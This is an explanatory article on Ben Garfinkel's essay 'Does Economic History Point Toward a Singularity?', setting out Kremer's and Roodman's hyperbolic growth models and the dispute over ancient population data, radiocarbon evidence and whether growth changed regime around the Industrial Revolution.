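# Ben Garfinkel's "Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?" and the dispute over hyperbolic growth

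## The essay and the growth models it questions

The world economy grows far faster today than it did in antiquity or the Middle Ages, and scholars disagree about how this change happened. Some think growth has been speeding up for ten thousand years, because a larger economy has more people to invent things. Others think growth stayed slow until something changed around the Industrial Revolution, and has been fast since. The disagreement affects forecasts, because a curve that fits the first account, extended past the present, reaches infinite output at a finite date, which is all that "singularity" means in this debate.

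Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, looked into the question as a hobby project and posted *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* on the Effective Altruism Forum on 2 September 2020. He found little in the historical data to support the first account. Eleven weeks earlier, David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), had published a mathematical model of that account. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) explains the model to general readers, and *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) sets out the technical work.

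### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A single equation covers the kinds of growth at issue:

growth rate = s × y^b

Here y is the size of the economy, s is a constant, and b is the growth exponent. Economists usually measure y by gross world product (GWP), the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year, though for the distant past they often use population instead. If b is 0, y^b always equals 1, so the growth rate is constant. This is exponential growth, in which each doubling takes as long as the last. If b is above 0, growth is hyperbolic. At b = 1, doubling the economy doubles its growth rate, and at b = 0.55, it raises the rate by about 46%.

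Such a curve reaches infinity on a particular date because its doubling times keep shrinking by the same proportion. If b = 1 and the economy starts out growing at 3% a year, the first doubling takes about 17 years, by which time the growth rate has reached 6%. The next doubling takes about 8 years, the one after that about 4, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into about 33 years. The singularity is the end of that period, when the doubling time reaches zero. *1960*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, showed the same pattern to a wide readership by plotting how long the world economy took to double at each point in history.

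The general result takes a few lines. The growth rate is the yearly change in y divided by y, so

dy/dt = s × y^(1+b)

Now consider y^(−b), a quantity that shrinks as the economy grows and reaches zero only when y is infinite. By the chain rule it changes at the rate −b × y^(−b−1) × dy/dt, which simplifies to −b × s. That is a constant, so y^(−b) falls in a straight line. Dividing its present value by b × s gives the time it has left, and since s × y^b is just the present growth rate, the answer is

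years to the singularity = 1 / (b × current growth rate)

At 3% growth, the wait until the singularity is about 33 years if the exponent b is 1 and about 61 years if b is 0.55. The wait grows without limit as b approaches 0, but it is finite for any b above 0, and there is no singularity at b = 0.

### Kremer's model: people, ideas, output, people

Nothing in the equation explains why growth should depend on size. The economist Michael Kremer offered a reason in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the paper that Garfinkel chiefly set out to examine. Inventing a better plough takes the same effort whether ten farmers will use it or ten million. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, twice as many people will come up with twice as many inventions, and everybody can use all of them. So in Kremer's model, technology grows at a percentage rate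 of g × p, where p is population and g is research productivity per person.

Better technology raises output. In the model, output equals A × p^α, where A is the level of technology, p is population, and α is a number below 1. Land does not grow, so each extra worker adds less than the one before, and income per person falls as population rises if technology stays the same.

The last step turns output back into people. Kremer assumed a Malthusian economy, one in which population rises whenever income per person exceeds a subsistence level and falls whenever income drops below it. An invention makes people briefly richer, they multiply, and crowding brings income down again. What remains of the invention is a larger population. For income per person to end up where it began, population must grow 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. If 1−α, the share of output that goes to land, is one third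 (a generous figure, in Kremer's view), then 1% better technology eventually supports 3% more people. Joining the steps gives

growth rate of population = [g / (1−α)] × p

This is the growth equation with b = 1. Because income per person stays constant, GWP grows in proportion to population and follows the same law.

b is exactly 1 only under the convenient assumption that existing technology helps inventors in proportion to its level. Kremer also worked through a more general version, due to the economist Charles Jones, in which the yearly addition to technology is g × p × A^φ. In the simple model φ = 1, so each inventor raises technology by a fixed percentage. With φ = 0, each inventor adds a fixed amount, and b drops to about two thirds. A negative φ means that ideas get harder to find as technology advances. In general b = 1 − (1−φ)(1−α). Roodman noted that a modern estimate by Nicholas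 Bloom and colleagues corresponds to a φ of about −2.1. If land's share is one third, that puts b slightly below zero, and growth is no longer hyperbolic. But Kremer also considered a version with capital and a land share of 0.1, in which the same φ gives a b of about 0.7. Garfinkel's essay raised a similar difficulty. With more recent data for a key parameter, the model may stop predicting hyperbolic growth, and whether it does depends on how the parameter is estimated.

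In Kremer's fuller model, population takes time to grow, so income rises slowly as technology accelerates, and families have fewer children once they are rich enough. Kremer therefore did not predict an infinite population. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and announced, presumably in jest, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population did not follow the curve. According to Roodman, its growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

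### Roodman's model: growth with accidents

Roodman modelled gross world product (GWP), which he thought was a better guide than population to the world's capacity to innovate. His preferred series starts in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, based on 4 million people each living on a subsistence income of $400 a year, and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. Until about 1800, most people lived barely above subsistence, so the series mostly follows population and shares the weaknesses of the ancient population figures.

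He also gave a more general reason to expect acceleration. Textbook growth models usually assume that technology improves at a fixed rate that nothing in the economy affects, which produces steady growth. Roodman asked what happens if society invests part of its output in technology, as it does in everything else. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, investment doubles all four. Twice the labour, capital and skills, used with technology twice as good, yield four times the output. The economy can now invest four times as much, so each stock rises from 2 units to 6 in the next generation, and output rises ninefold, to 36.

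Real history also has plagues, wars and lucky discoveries in it. Kremer's regressions had attached a single random error to growth over each interval between data points, which left out the way shocks compound within an interval. Roodman borrowed a technique from the mathematics of finance to let chance act at every instant. With b in place of his B, the equation is

dY = (s × Y^(1+b) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+b)) dW

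Y is GWP, and dY is its change over an instant dt. The term s × Y^(1+b) is the hyperbolic law given earlier. The term δ × Y allows for a constant percentage gain or loss at any level of GWP, and the fitted value of δ is close to zero. The last term adds random shocks, where dW is one tiny step of a random walk and σ sets how much such steps matter. Roodman chose the square-root form because it keeps the equation solvable, and he conceded that it might overstate or understate how random history has been.

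Shocks in this model have lasting effects. An epidemic that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, while inventing the wheel a thousand years earlier would speed up later growth. Roodman looked for the parameter values that made the recorded series most probable, treating each data point as the starting point for the next. His preferred estimate of b was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05.

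He then used the fitted equation to simulate alternative histories starting in 10,000 BCE. Of the twenty he plotted, one reached a singularity by 3000 BCE, and others had not reached one by 5000 CE. Across 10,000 simulations, actual GWP stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles, a good fit overall, although nineteenth-century growth was faster than the earlier data would have suggested. Simulations starting from 2019 gave a median singularity date of 2047, plus or minus 16 years. That margin is the uncertainty about the median, not the range of dates in which the singularity would fall. It also doesn't account for the choice of data. Starting the series a million years ago, or using annual figures after 1950 instead of one per decade, moved the median to dates between 2041 and 2073.

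The 2047 date implies a much shorter wait than the 61 years that the simple formula gives for b = 0.55. The difference comes almost entirely from the growth rate. Roodman's fitted values of s and b imply that an economy as large as the world's in 2019 should grow at about 7% a year, and at that rate the formula gives a wait of about 26 years. In his data, GWP grew by about 3% in 2019, so the 2047 date assumes growth at more than twice the actual rate.

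Roodman called the future that the model projects impossible, and did not offer the date as a literal forecast. He took the infinity to mean that the equation omits something that matters when growth is extreme. New techniques take time to spread, and people change how much they save and invest when their circumstances change. Energy and natural resources also limit growth. When he added a stock of resources that production could use up, the take-off exhausted it and output crashed. He concluded that the human economy is unstable over the long run and might surge or collapse, whereas in conventional models it settles into steady growth.

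### What the essay claims

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* tests a claim that Garfinkel named the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis. It holds that, from at least the beginning of farming until the twentieth century, the growth rate of total output tended to rise in proportion to the size of the world economy. Taken strictly, "in proportion" means b = 1. In a comment under the essay, Roodman objected that a singularity requires only b above 0 and that his own estimate was 0.55. Garfinkel agreed that b above 0 was the more important question, and explained that he had begun with b = 1 and never fully revised the text, so some passages test b = 1 and others test b above 0. This matters for anyone citing the essay, because evidence against b = 1 may not be evidence against b = 0.55.

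Garfinkel reported "very little empirical support" for the hypothesis. He accepted that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but saw almost nothing to suggest that this continued an older trend. He wrote that a one-off transition was "at least as consistent with the evidence", which is a weaker claim than saying that one happened. He considered most estimates of growth before the modern era extremely unreliable, and concluded overall that we don't know how growth behaved then. In a later addendum he named the two readings "stable dynamics", in which one growth process ran from early farming to the twentieth century, and "phase transition", in which the process itself changed around the Industrial Revolution. He leaned toward the second, for reasons that come mostly from economic historians and not from the long-run growth figures. About the future, he concluded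 only that people have less reason to expect an explosion in growth than they might otherwise suppose.

Garfinkel wrote nearly all of his essay before Roodman's report appeared, so it was not a rebuttal, although it came out soon afterward. He strongly recommended the report to his readers, and each man thanked the other for comments on drafts. They also mostly tested different things. Roodman's formal test compared hyperbolic growth with growth at one constant rate since 10,000 BCE, and it overwhelmingly rejected the constant rate. Garfinkel's alternative to hyperbolic growth was a step change, not a constant rate. If growth had stayed slow until the eighteenth century and then moved to a faster pace, the test would have rejected a constant rate just as strongly, so Roodman's result cannot decide between hyperbolic growth and a step change. Clear evidence of whether growth was already accelerating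 in the millennia before the Industrial Revolution could decide between them, but the figures are least reliable for those millennia.

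## What the evidence before 1500 can show

Until about 1800, output rose and fell with population, so whether growth was already speeding up before 1500 depends mostly on how population grew. China and Rome took censuses, but few other ancient societies did, and no country held a modern one until the late eighteenth century. Historians have only a rough idea of the population of most of the world before 1500.

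### Where the ancient figures come from

Kremer and Roodman both relied on the *Atlas of World Population History*, a 1978 book by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Roodman cited them when he explained to Open Philanthropy's readers how anyone could know the population in 5000 BCE. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who compiled historical atlases for the general public. He and Jones acknowledged, half-jokingly, that they had occasionally made figures up.

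According to Kremer, the population figures before 200 BCE rest on archaeological and anthropological evidence, and the later ones mainly on historical sources such as the Roman and Chinese censuses. Garfinkel reported in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that, as far as he could tell, all of Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE derive from "a single speculative paragraph" in a book published decades earlier. The figures between 4000 and 500 BCE are 7, 14, 27, 50 and 100 million. They roughly double at each step, which looks more like a rule of thumb than a series of measurements.

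A year after Garfinkel's essay, the Yale economist Guinnane (2021) examined McEvedy and Jones's methods in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* and concluded that their figures for most countries before 1500 are little more than guesses. Where they had no evidence for a country, they often used the growth rate of a similar one. In their figures, Afghanistan has exactly half of Iran's population in every year before 1900, and the populations of 35% of all countries double between year 1 and the year 1000. Elsewhere they based their estimates on what kind of economy they judged a place to have and how many people it could feed, so using those estimates to measure the economy is circular. Even for England, they had the population growing by 0.26% a year between 1650 and 1700, while historians who later worked from births and deaths found that it shrank slightly.

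They also liked their world total for year 1 because it was 100 million below the accepted figure for the year 1000. This, they wrote, made it fit better on the rising exponential curve that "everyone agrees best describes mankind's population growth".

A great deal depends on that one total. Kremer's table gives 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in year 1 and 545 million in 1600. To get the average yearly growth over a period, take the natural logarithm of the end figure divided by the start figure, and divide by the number of years. Growth then comes to 0.037% a year before year 1 and 0.073% after it. Kremer cited this doubling as evidence that the trend was older than the Industrial Revolution. But here is what happens if the total for year 1 is wrong and the other two figures are right:

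| Population in year 1 | Yearly growth, 10,000 BCE to year 1 | Yearly growth, year 1 to 1600 |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million (a third lower) | 0.033% | 0.098% |
| 170 million (Kremer's figure) | 0.037% | 0.073% |
| 255 million (half as much again) | 0.042% | 0.047% |

At about 277 million the two rates are equal, so there is no acceleration. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who wrote a long reply to the essay, thought that errors much larger than a factor of 1.5 were quite possible. Though he disagreed with Garfinkel about much else, he was inclined to accept that the figures for year 1 to 1500 could not show whether growth had sped up.

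### Kremer's defence of the data

Kremer knew that the figures were rough, but argued that random errors would make the evidence for his theory look weaker than it is. If the population at some date is recorded as too low, growth after that date will look too fast, because it is measured from a false low point. The data will show a small population growing quickly, whereas the theory predicts that small populations grow slowly. If a link between size and growth shows up despite many such errors, the true link should be stronger.

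That holds on average over many random errors, but one mistake at a crucial date can still undermine the argument. In the table above, if the total for year 1 were too low, estimated growth would be too slow before that year and too fast afterwards, so the table would show an acceleration that never happened.

Guinnane also showed that the errors in the atlas are not random. McEvedy and Jones rounded populations below 1 million to the nearest 100,000 and those above 100 million to the nearest 5 million, so larger populations have larger errors. When he simulated the digits lost to rounding, the error was correlated with the true population in 72% to 94% of trials, depending on the year and the error distribution he assumed. His simulation used country figures, though, and he did not discuss Kremer. Rounding a world total of 170 million to the nearest 5 million does little harm compared with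 an error of 50%, and it matters less than the habit of filling gaps to suit a preconceived picture.

Kremer had considered this too. He wrote that if McEvedy and Jones had any picture in mind, it was one in which population jumps after a great invention and then levels off, and that wherever they had filled a gap with steady exponential growth, they had made his theory harder to confirm. This is a fair answer to much of Guinnane's criticism, but it works less well for year 1. McEvedy and Jones liked their total for that year because it was well below the one for the year 1000, and a lower total makes later growth look faster.

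Kremer also checked his result by repeating the test on three older sets of estimates, which gave similar results. But the sets are not independent. Newberry explains in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* that most of them make small changes to earlier estimates, which were themselves revisions of still earlier ones. Colin Clark compiled one of Kremer's three sets. John Durand, who compiled another, graded Clark's estimates from A to D and gave most of them a D, meaning that Clark had assumed a growth rate without any specific data for the place and period.

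### Testing for acceleration before the Industrial Revolution

Garfinkel fitted the growth equation to the population figures. Starting with the figure for 10,000 BCE, he added one data point at a time and estimated the growth exponent b at each step. The estimate was not significantly above 0 until about 1750, though it was significantly below 1. With data up to 1700, the confidence interval for b ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5.

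That interval is consistent with exponential growth, but also with considerable acceleration. In Kremer's table, population rises from 5 million in 5000 BCE to 610 million in 1700. With b at 0.5, the growth rate at the end of that period would be 11 times as high as at the beginning. Garfinkel's failure to detect a trend therefore does not show that there was none.

The result also depends on how one weights the intervals between data points, which shrink from 5,000 years at the start to 50 at the end. When Garfinkel gave longer intervals more weight, b became significantly greater than 0 for most of the period. Nearly all of the change came from the interval between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, when population supposedly rose from 4 to 5 million, or less than 0.005% a year. That interval covers more than two fifths of the time from 10,000 BCE to 1700, so weighting by length gives its very slow growth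 a lot of influence. When he left it out, b was again not significantly above 0 until roughly the Industrial Revolution.

Kremer had done a similar exercise and found more support for his theory. He gave long intervals more weight, reasoning that chance fluctuations average out over them. With that weighting, population was a significant predictor of growth at every date after 4000 BCE. Without the weighting, the link disappeared in the second century, returned in 1000, and disappeared again with the Mongol conquests and the Black Death. However, his data start a million years ago and include hundreds of thousands of years in which population barely grew. Part of the trend he found therefore reflects the difference between foragers and farmers, whereas Garfinkel asked what happened after farming began.

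Garfinkel also compared two curves directly and found that an exponential curve fitted the figures from 5000 BCE until a couple of centuries before the Industrial Revolution better than a hyperbolic one with b = 1. When he included the figure for 10,000 BCE, both fitted about equally badly. Roodman's objection to testing only b = 1 applies here, because the comparison leaves out values of b between 0 and 1. Garfinkel explained that he had mostly tested whether b was above 0 when he used McEvedy and Jones, and whether it was 1 when he used archaeological graphs. He said the graphs were too crude to distinguish values of b closer together than 0 and 1, and admitted that mixing the two tests was potentially misleading.

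Roodman also complained that *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* never specified what result would count in favour of hyperbolic growth. Any curve "fits" if its discrepancies can be attributed to chance, so a test needs some account of how chance works. Garfinkel accepted this too and proposed, as a minimum standard, that the estimate of b should not be significantly below 0.5, given accurate data from 5000 BCE to 1700 and a plausible treatment of chance. By that standard, his interval of −0.2 to 0.5 would be borderline. He gave none of these results much weight because he regarded many of the data points as close to "armchair guesses".

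Christiano doubted that a regression on growth rates was the right tool, because it is so sensitive to noise. He preferred to compare growth over the longest possible intervals. If population grew fivefold between year 0 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by 13,000. He argued that estimates of the earlier population are not uncertain enough to allow that much growth, so growth must have accelerated. Garfinkel replied that faster growth in one period might be due to chance, and that only a regression that allows for chance can test this.

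Christiano's method is simpler, but it depends even more on the population estimate for year 1, as he recognised. If population only doubled between year 0 and 1500, the same reasoning gives hundredfold growth over the previous 10,000 years, which he found far more plausible. The effect is just as large with Kremer's numbers. At the rate that took population from 170 million in year 1 to 610 million in 1700, it would have grown about 1,800-fold in the 10,000 years before year 1, compared with 42-fold in Kremer's table. If the population in year 1 was 255 million instead, the method implies 170-fold growth and the table 64-fold, and bad data could easily produce a gap of that size.

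The physicist Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, fitted curves to world population from 10,000 BCE to 2023. His fit has both a mild acceleration before the Industrial Revolution and a break near its beginning. On his curve, growth was nearly exponential until about 3000 BCE, at a rate that would multiply population by 2.7 every 2,800 years. It then sped up gradually, and by 1191 the growth rate was about twice its initial value. Around 1693 growth became roughly four times faster and switched to a steeper hyperbolic curve.

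Yakovenko's figures before 1800, however, come from HYDE, a Dutch database of historical estimates. Newberry compared an earlier version of HYDE with McEvedy and Jones and found the two essentially identical, apart from better numbers for recent decades and some regional additions. Yakovenko's gradual acceleration therefore rests on much the same guesses as Kremer's, so it can't confirm them.

### Evidence from genes and radiocarbon

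Garfinkel also looked for evidence that did not derive from McEvedy and Jones. An early draft gave more weight to genetic studies, which infer the size of past populations from the diversity of people's DNA today. A commenter on the essay pointed out that these studies estimate "effective population size", a measure of genetic diversity that is around 10,000 for humans and can fall while the number of people rises. If farmers wipe out a distant tribe and fill its land with their own more numerous descendants, for example, there are more people but less diversity. Ancient DNA suggests that such replacements happened often. Garfinkel had hoped that growth in the genetic measure would at least roughly follow population growth, but he agreed that it probably did not.

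Radiocarbon population estimates use a more direct clue, since more people leave behind more charcoal, bone and other organic remains. Laboratories date these remains by how much radioactive carbon they have left. Researchers turn each date into a spread of likely calendar years, add up the spreads for a whole region, and correct for the fact that older remains are more likely to have decayed. The height of the resulting curve shows how large the population was relative to other periods, but not how many people there were.

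Garfinkel saw a short, very steep rise in most of the published population curves. Archaeologists often attributed it to the start of intensive farming in the region. In many of the curves, population then stayed flat or fell. Over the few thousand years around such a rise, population grew about as fast as it is usually estimated to have grown from year 1 to 1500. If that is right, population had grown that fast before. Garfinkel worked from the graphs and summary figures in the papers and did no statistical analysis of his own.

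The central Mediterranean is a good example of the pattern. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* draws on 5,263 dates from 1,330 sites. Activity there was low until about 8,100 years ago, rose to a sharp peak about 600 years later, and then declined for a thousand years.

Christiano was not persuaded by such shapes. He had simulated smoothly accelerating growth with large random shocks, and the individual runs looked much the same. He also suspected that archaeologists dated the start of "intensive agriculture" by looking for the point where population took off, in which case the match between the two dates would not be evidence of a link. Garfinkel could not rule this out. In at least one region, though, the two dates come from different evidence. *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* found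 that population growth on the Japanese island of Kyushu changed markedly about 100 years after the earliest traces of rice farming. That supports a link between farming and a jump in growth there, but the analysis covers too short a period to show the long-run pattern of growth.

Over longer periods, some of the radiocarbon evidence is hard to reconcile with a hyperbolic trend. In *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, Zahid, Robinson and Kelly used 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the population there grew by an average of 0.041% a year, with fluctuations lasting a few centuries around a steady exponential trend. At that rate, it would have become about 17 times larger. If the growth rate had risen in proportion to the region's population, it would also have become about 17 times higher, or nearly five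 times higher with b at 0.55, but neither increase occurred. This is an imperfect test of Kremer's theory, which concerns everyone who could share inventions and not just the people of two American states, but estimates for North America as a whole show a similar long-run rate with no strong drift.

The same study counts against the view that farming began an era of faster population growth. The forager population of Wyoming and Colorado grew at about the same rate, 0.04%, as that of Europeans who were taking up farming in the same millennia. Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014), in *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, had found that growth rose after farming arrived in Europe. They compared radiocarbon dates with the share of young skeletons in cemeteries, which indicates how many children were being born, and the two agreed. Both findings can be true if farming brought a burst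 of growth that did not last. Zahid and colleagues allow for this, since over a century or so population could grow or shrink more than ten times as fast as the long-run trend.

Alex Lintz, who worked with Garfinkel on the project, tested Kremer's theory against radiocarbon data in a master's thesis. Garfinkel had told his readers to expect a more rigorous analysis from Lintz. Lintz found a few jumps and a lot of stagnation, with no clear long-run pattern until the last few hundred years. China's population seems to have stayed flat for thousands of years after farming began there. The thesis supports Garfinkel, but Lintz warned that much of the work was rushed and contained mistakes that still needed fixing, although Lintz recalled that the main results held up.

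Any such test has the weaknesses of the underlying method, which Crema (2022) reviews in *Statistical Inference of Prehistoric Demography from Frequency Distributions of Radiocarbon Dates*. Small samples produce peaks and dips by chance, and in a section headed "The Curse of Eyeballing" Crema warns against reading population changes straight off the curves, as Garfinkel had done. Archaeologists also choose what to date. They may well date more material from the first farming villages to learn when farming arrived, which would create a false boom where people expect a real one. In one European database, a single site has 184 dates, while more than half of the 4,213 sites have only one. Researchers can correct for this by merging dates from the same site that lie close together, but then they are counting occupied settlements rather than people. Garfinkel thought there was about a one-in-three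 chance that radiocarbon data are close to useless for deciding between the two readings.

Radiocarbon is also a poor check on the figures that matter most to the dispute, McEvedy and Jones's total for year 1 and how fast population grew over the next 1,500 years. Archaeologists use radiocarbon less for historical periods, because coins, documents and other evidence often date a site more cheaply and precisely. In the central Mediterranean, the curve is already hard to interpret after about 700 BCE.

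## One long acceleration or a change of regime

Growth certainly rose in the better recorded centuries after 1500, but a rise would be expected under both one long acceleration and a change of regime. So if the ancient figures are too poor to show whether growth was already speeding up, the later rise can't settle the question.

### What a fitted curve can show

Garfinkel gave an example in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. Suppose the world economy did not grow at all before 1700 and grew by a steady 2% a year afterwards. Growth does not accelerate within either era, but the economy is larger in the second, so fitting the growth equation to the whole series gives an exponent b significantly above 0. A positive b therefore shows only that the growth rate rose and stayed up. Garfinkel thought for this reason that people had made too much of Kremer's finding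 that b is close to 1 over the full record.

Roodman thought this went too far, because a wrong curve can be detected from the pattern of its errors. If someone fits a curve that levels off in 1950 to a population that keeps climbing, every error after 1950 will have the same sign. A hyperbola fitted to Garfinkel's imaginary history would also show a pattern, with a growth rate that is too low just after 1700 and too high later, because the curve keeps accelerating while actual growth stays at 2%. In Roodman's view, Kremer was the only earlier author who had specified the random errors well enough to use such patterns.

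Kremer's checks gave mixed results. He reported the Durbin–Watson statistic, which is near 2 when successive errors are unrelated and falls toward 0 when each resembles the one before. It was 1.10 for his full series, or 0.84 when he gave long intervals more weight, so successive errors did tend to be similar. He suspected a break around 200 BCE, with population growing faster before that date than his fitted line implied, perhaps because people were still settling empty land. He added that searching for a break without a date in mind tends to produce one by chance. Several other tests suggested that the relationship had been stable throughout.

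Kremer used a Chow test to look for a break at 1800, the date he had in mind for the Industrial Revolution. The test fits a relationship separately before and after a given year and checks whether the two fits differ by more than chance would explain. It did not reject a single stable relationship over the full series, but it did find a break when Kremer ended the series in 1960. The shorter series is arguably fairer, because his simple equation leaves out the fall in birth rates that slowed population growth after 1960. Kremer found a break in 1800 plausible because social and economic changes might have made each person more inventive, or a cluster of related inventions might have come within reach together.

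Roodman tested his own model more strictly by fitting it only to the data up to 1700, simulating many paths from there to 1820, and checking where actual gross world product (GWP) fell among them. Actual GWP in 1820, $741 billion, was at the 95th percentile. He did the same for 14 dates between 1600 and 2019. GWP was above the 90th percentile again in 1870 and 1913, even though the data used to fit the model by then included the earlier surge. The last four percentiles, all for dates since 1990, were low.

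Roodman gave the one value at the 95th percentile a p-value of about 0.1, which is not remarkable, but three in a row above the 90th percentile are harder to attribute to chance. If the 14 results were independent, as his model requires, such a run would occur among them only about 1% of the time. Fitting a hyperbola to a step would also tend to produce high values followed by low ones, although falling birth rates could explain the recent low ones.

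Roodman himself wrote that the run of three high values strongly suggested a break with the past in the nineteenth century, and in his comment on Garfinkel's essay he granted that accelerations "may be best seen as episodic". But this concession concerns one kind of randomness, in which each stretch of growth is independent of the last. Christiano pointed out that a stagnant period is more likely to be followed by another stagnant one. A hyperbolic model that allowed for long good and bad spells would make three high values in a row less surprising.

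### The argument from simplicity

Kremer had asked why anyone would replace a simple theory that fits the data with a series of particular historical events. Christiano turned this into an argument about probability. A model with more adjustable numbers can fit more histories, so a good fit is less impressive, and any particular setting of those numbers was less likely to begin with. He compared Roodman's model with the economist Robin Hanson's model of three successive eras of exponential growth. Hanson's model needs three growth rates and two dates, while the shape of a hyperbola depends mainly on s and b. Christiano added that people take the three eras seriously only because of a folk belief in an agricultural and an industrial revolution, and that this belief rests on the same sort of guesswork that Garfinkel rejects in the population figures.

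The argument from simplicity is weaker for the period since farming began, which is the period in dispute. A model in which the growth rate changes once needs two growth rates and a date, one more number than the hyperbola. Garfinkel accepted that simplicity counts for something, but thought that what historians know about how economies changed counts for at least as much. He also doubted that simple curves extrapolate well. When something has recently started to grow faster, a hyperbola will often be the simplest acceptable fit, but he thought the explanation more often turns out to be a one-off change.

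The two men also weighted the centuries differently. In Roodman's series, GWP doubles about 15 times between 10,000 BCE and 2019, and more than two fifths of those doublings come after 1820, in the last 2% of that period. Christiano expected growth to accelerate each time output had doubled a certain number of times, so he counted the whole span from 10,000 BCE to 1500 as only about a third of the evidence. He said that growth sped up continuously after 1500 and that the three-era picture fits that later period terribly.

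Garfinkel replied that a phase transition need not look abrupt in world figures, because new ways of producing things spread unevenly across countries. He also suspected that growth between 1500 and 1800 was partly due to a lucky accident, the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas in the Old World.

A sudden change in one part of the world economy can look gradual in the world total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of the world economy starts growing at 2% a year while the rest continues at 0.1%. The fast part then gains on the rest by about 1.9% a year. To reach half of all output, it has to grow 99-fold relative to the rest, which takes ln(99) / 0.019, or about 240 years.

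| Years since the step | Fast part's share of output | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.12% a year |
| 100 | 6% | 0.22% a year |
| 200 | 31% | 0.69% a year |
| 242 | 50% | 1.05% a year |
| 300 | 75% | 1.53% a year |
| 400 | 95% | 1.91% a year |

The world growth rate rises for centuries without a jump, even though the growth rate of neither part of the economy rises after year 0. But the world rate rises steeply relative to output. In the first 242 years, output grows 2.5-fold and the growth rate almost ninefold, which would require a b of about 2.4. Anyone expecting a b of 0.55 would find growth surprisingly fast for a time, as Roodman found growth in the nineteenth century.

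Christiano used the same mechanism to defend continuity. If one small group has been speeding up gradually, world growth may seem to take off suddenly once that group is large enough to affect the total. World totals can therefore mislead in either direction about whether a change was gradual or sudden. Finding out which it was requires looking at the places where growth took off and at what was driving it.

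### Why growth might have changed

In his addendum, Garfinkel gave five reasons for leaning toward a phase transition. One was that most prominent economic historians describe the Industrial Revolution that way, and he could not think of any who favoured stable dynamics. Joel Mokyr stresses a new culture of progress, in which people came to believe that science could improve their lives. In Robert Allen's account, expanding trade raised English wages, and high wages alongside cheap coal made it profitable to invent labour-saving machines. Growth that had begun with trade then came to depend on invention, and spread abroad. Christiano answered that Allen's story starts with a boom before the supposed tipping point, and that he mostly wanted to be able to forecast a boom of that kind. Garfinkel admitted that the historians' evidence is far from great and that they disagree about a lot.

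His next reason was that industrialisation began in one small place. If more people means more inventions, it is odd that Britain produced so many of the key ones while China, with roughly thirty times the population, made negligible technological progress. Kremer's theory does not imply that the largest country will lead, since inventions spread, but it does not explain Britain's lead either. Christiano attributed the difference to noise. He guessed, without checking, that if someone had used Roodman's model in the year 1000 to forecast an industrial revolution, the timing would have been uncertain by 500 to 1,000 years. Britain's lead is small on that scale, and he thought China would probably have followed within a few centuries. By the figures he had found, China's population more than doubled between 1700 and 1800.

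Garfinkel attributed that surge to American crops, which grew on land too poor for rice or wheat, and to wider markets. He cited estimates in *The Economic History of China* that between 1600 and 1840 income per person fell by about a quarter and industry's share of the economy by half. Christiano accepted that the surge sounded like a blip. He still thought China would probably have innovated rapidly again within 500 years, or if not, within the 500 years after that.

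This defence reconciles the theory with the case of China by allowing for errors of 500 years, but a theory with margins that wide cannot explain why growth took off in Britain around 1800. Christiano doubted that calling events "contingent and complicated" instead of "noise" made much practical difference, though he agreed that unmodelled contingencies make the singularity dates from Roodman's model untrustworthy.

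Garfinkel also pointed to countries whose growth differs far more than their size can explain. For much of its history, South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's because of institutions. Perhaps institutional barriers once held back every country and now hold back only some. Kremer had an answer to part of this. He wrote that Belgium is richer than Zaire because it has the skills and institutions to use technology that others invented. Bad institutions can hold a country back for a long time, but if they are no more common when the world has more people, they will not hide the long-run effect of population.

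Kremer looked for evidence that size matters in regions that had lost contact with each other when the seas rose at the end of the ice age. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by land area. The Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and had lost the ability to make bone tools. If size were irrelevant, the chance of this exact order would be 1 in 24. Four regions are not many, and they differed in more than size, but this evidence does not depend on the guesses about ancient world population. It supports the idea that more people produce more inventions, though it does not rule out a later change in how fast they did so.

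Roodman objected to contrasting institutions with technology. Economists use "technology" for anything that raises the output a society gets from given resources, including laws and customs. More people may also mean more societies trying different arrangements and copying the ones that work. Garfinkel doubted that institutions improve by accumulating ideas in this way, and thought that deeper structural forces shape them. If Garfinkel is right, Kremer's mechanism does not explain the largest changes of the last few centuries, even if the variable A in Kremer's equations can represent them.

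Garfinkel's fourth reason was that economists have built formal models with a phase transition. In one type, an industrial sector overtakes farming once technology is advanced enough, and growth speeds up. In another, more machinery per worker eventually makes education worth paying for. Garfinkel did not endorse any of these models. Roodman said he had seen no simple theory of episodes, meaning equations in which the present state of the economy produces one burst of growth after another. He noted that adding up several exponentials implies that the growth behind every revolution was already under way 12,000 years ago but too small to measure. His point counts more against a general theory of repeated revolutions than against a single transition, which is all Garfinkel's case needs.

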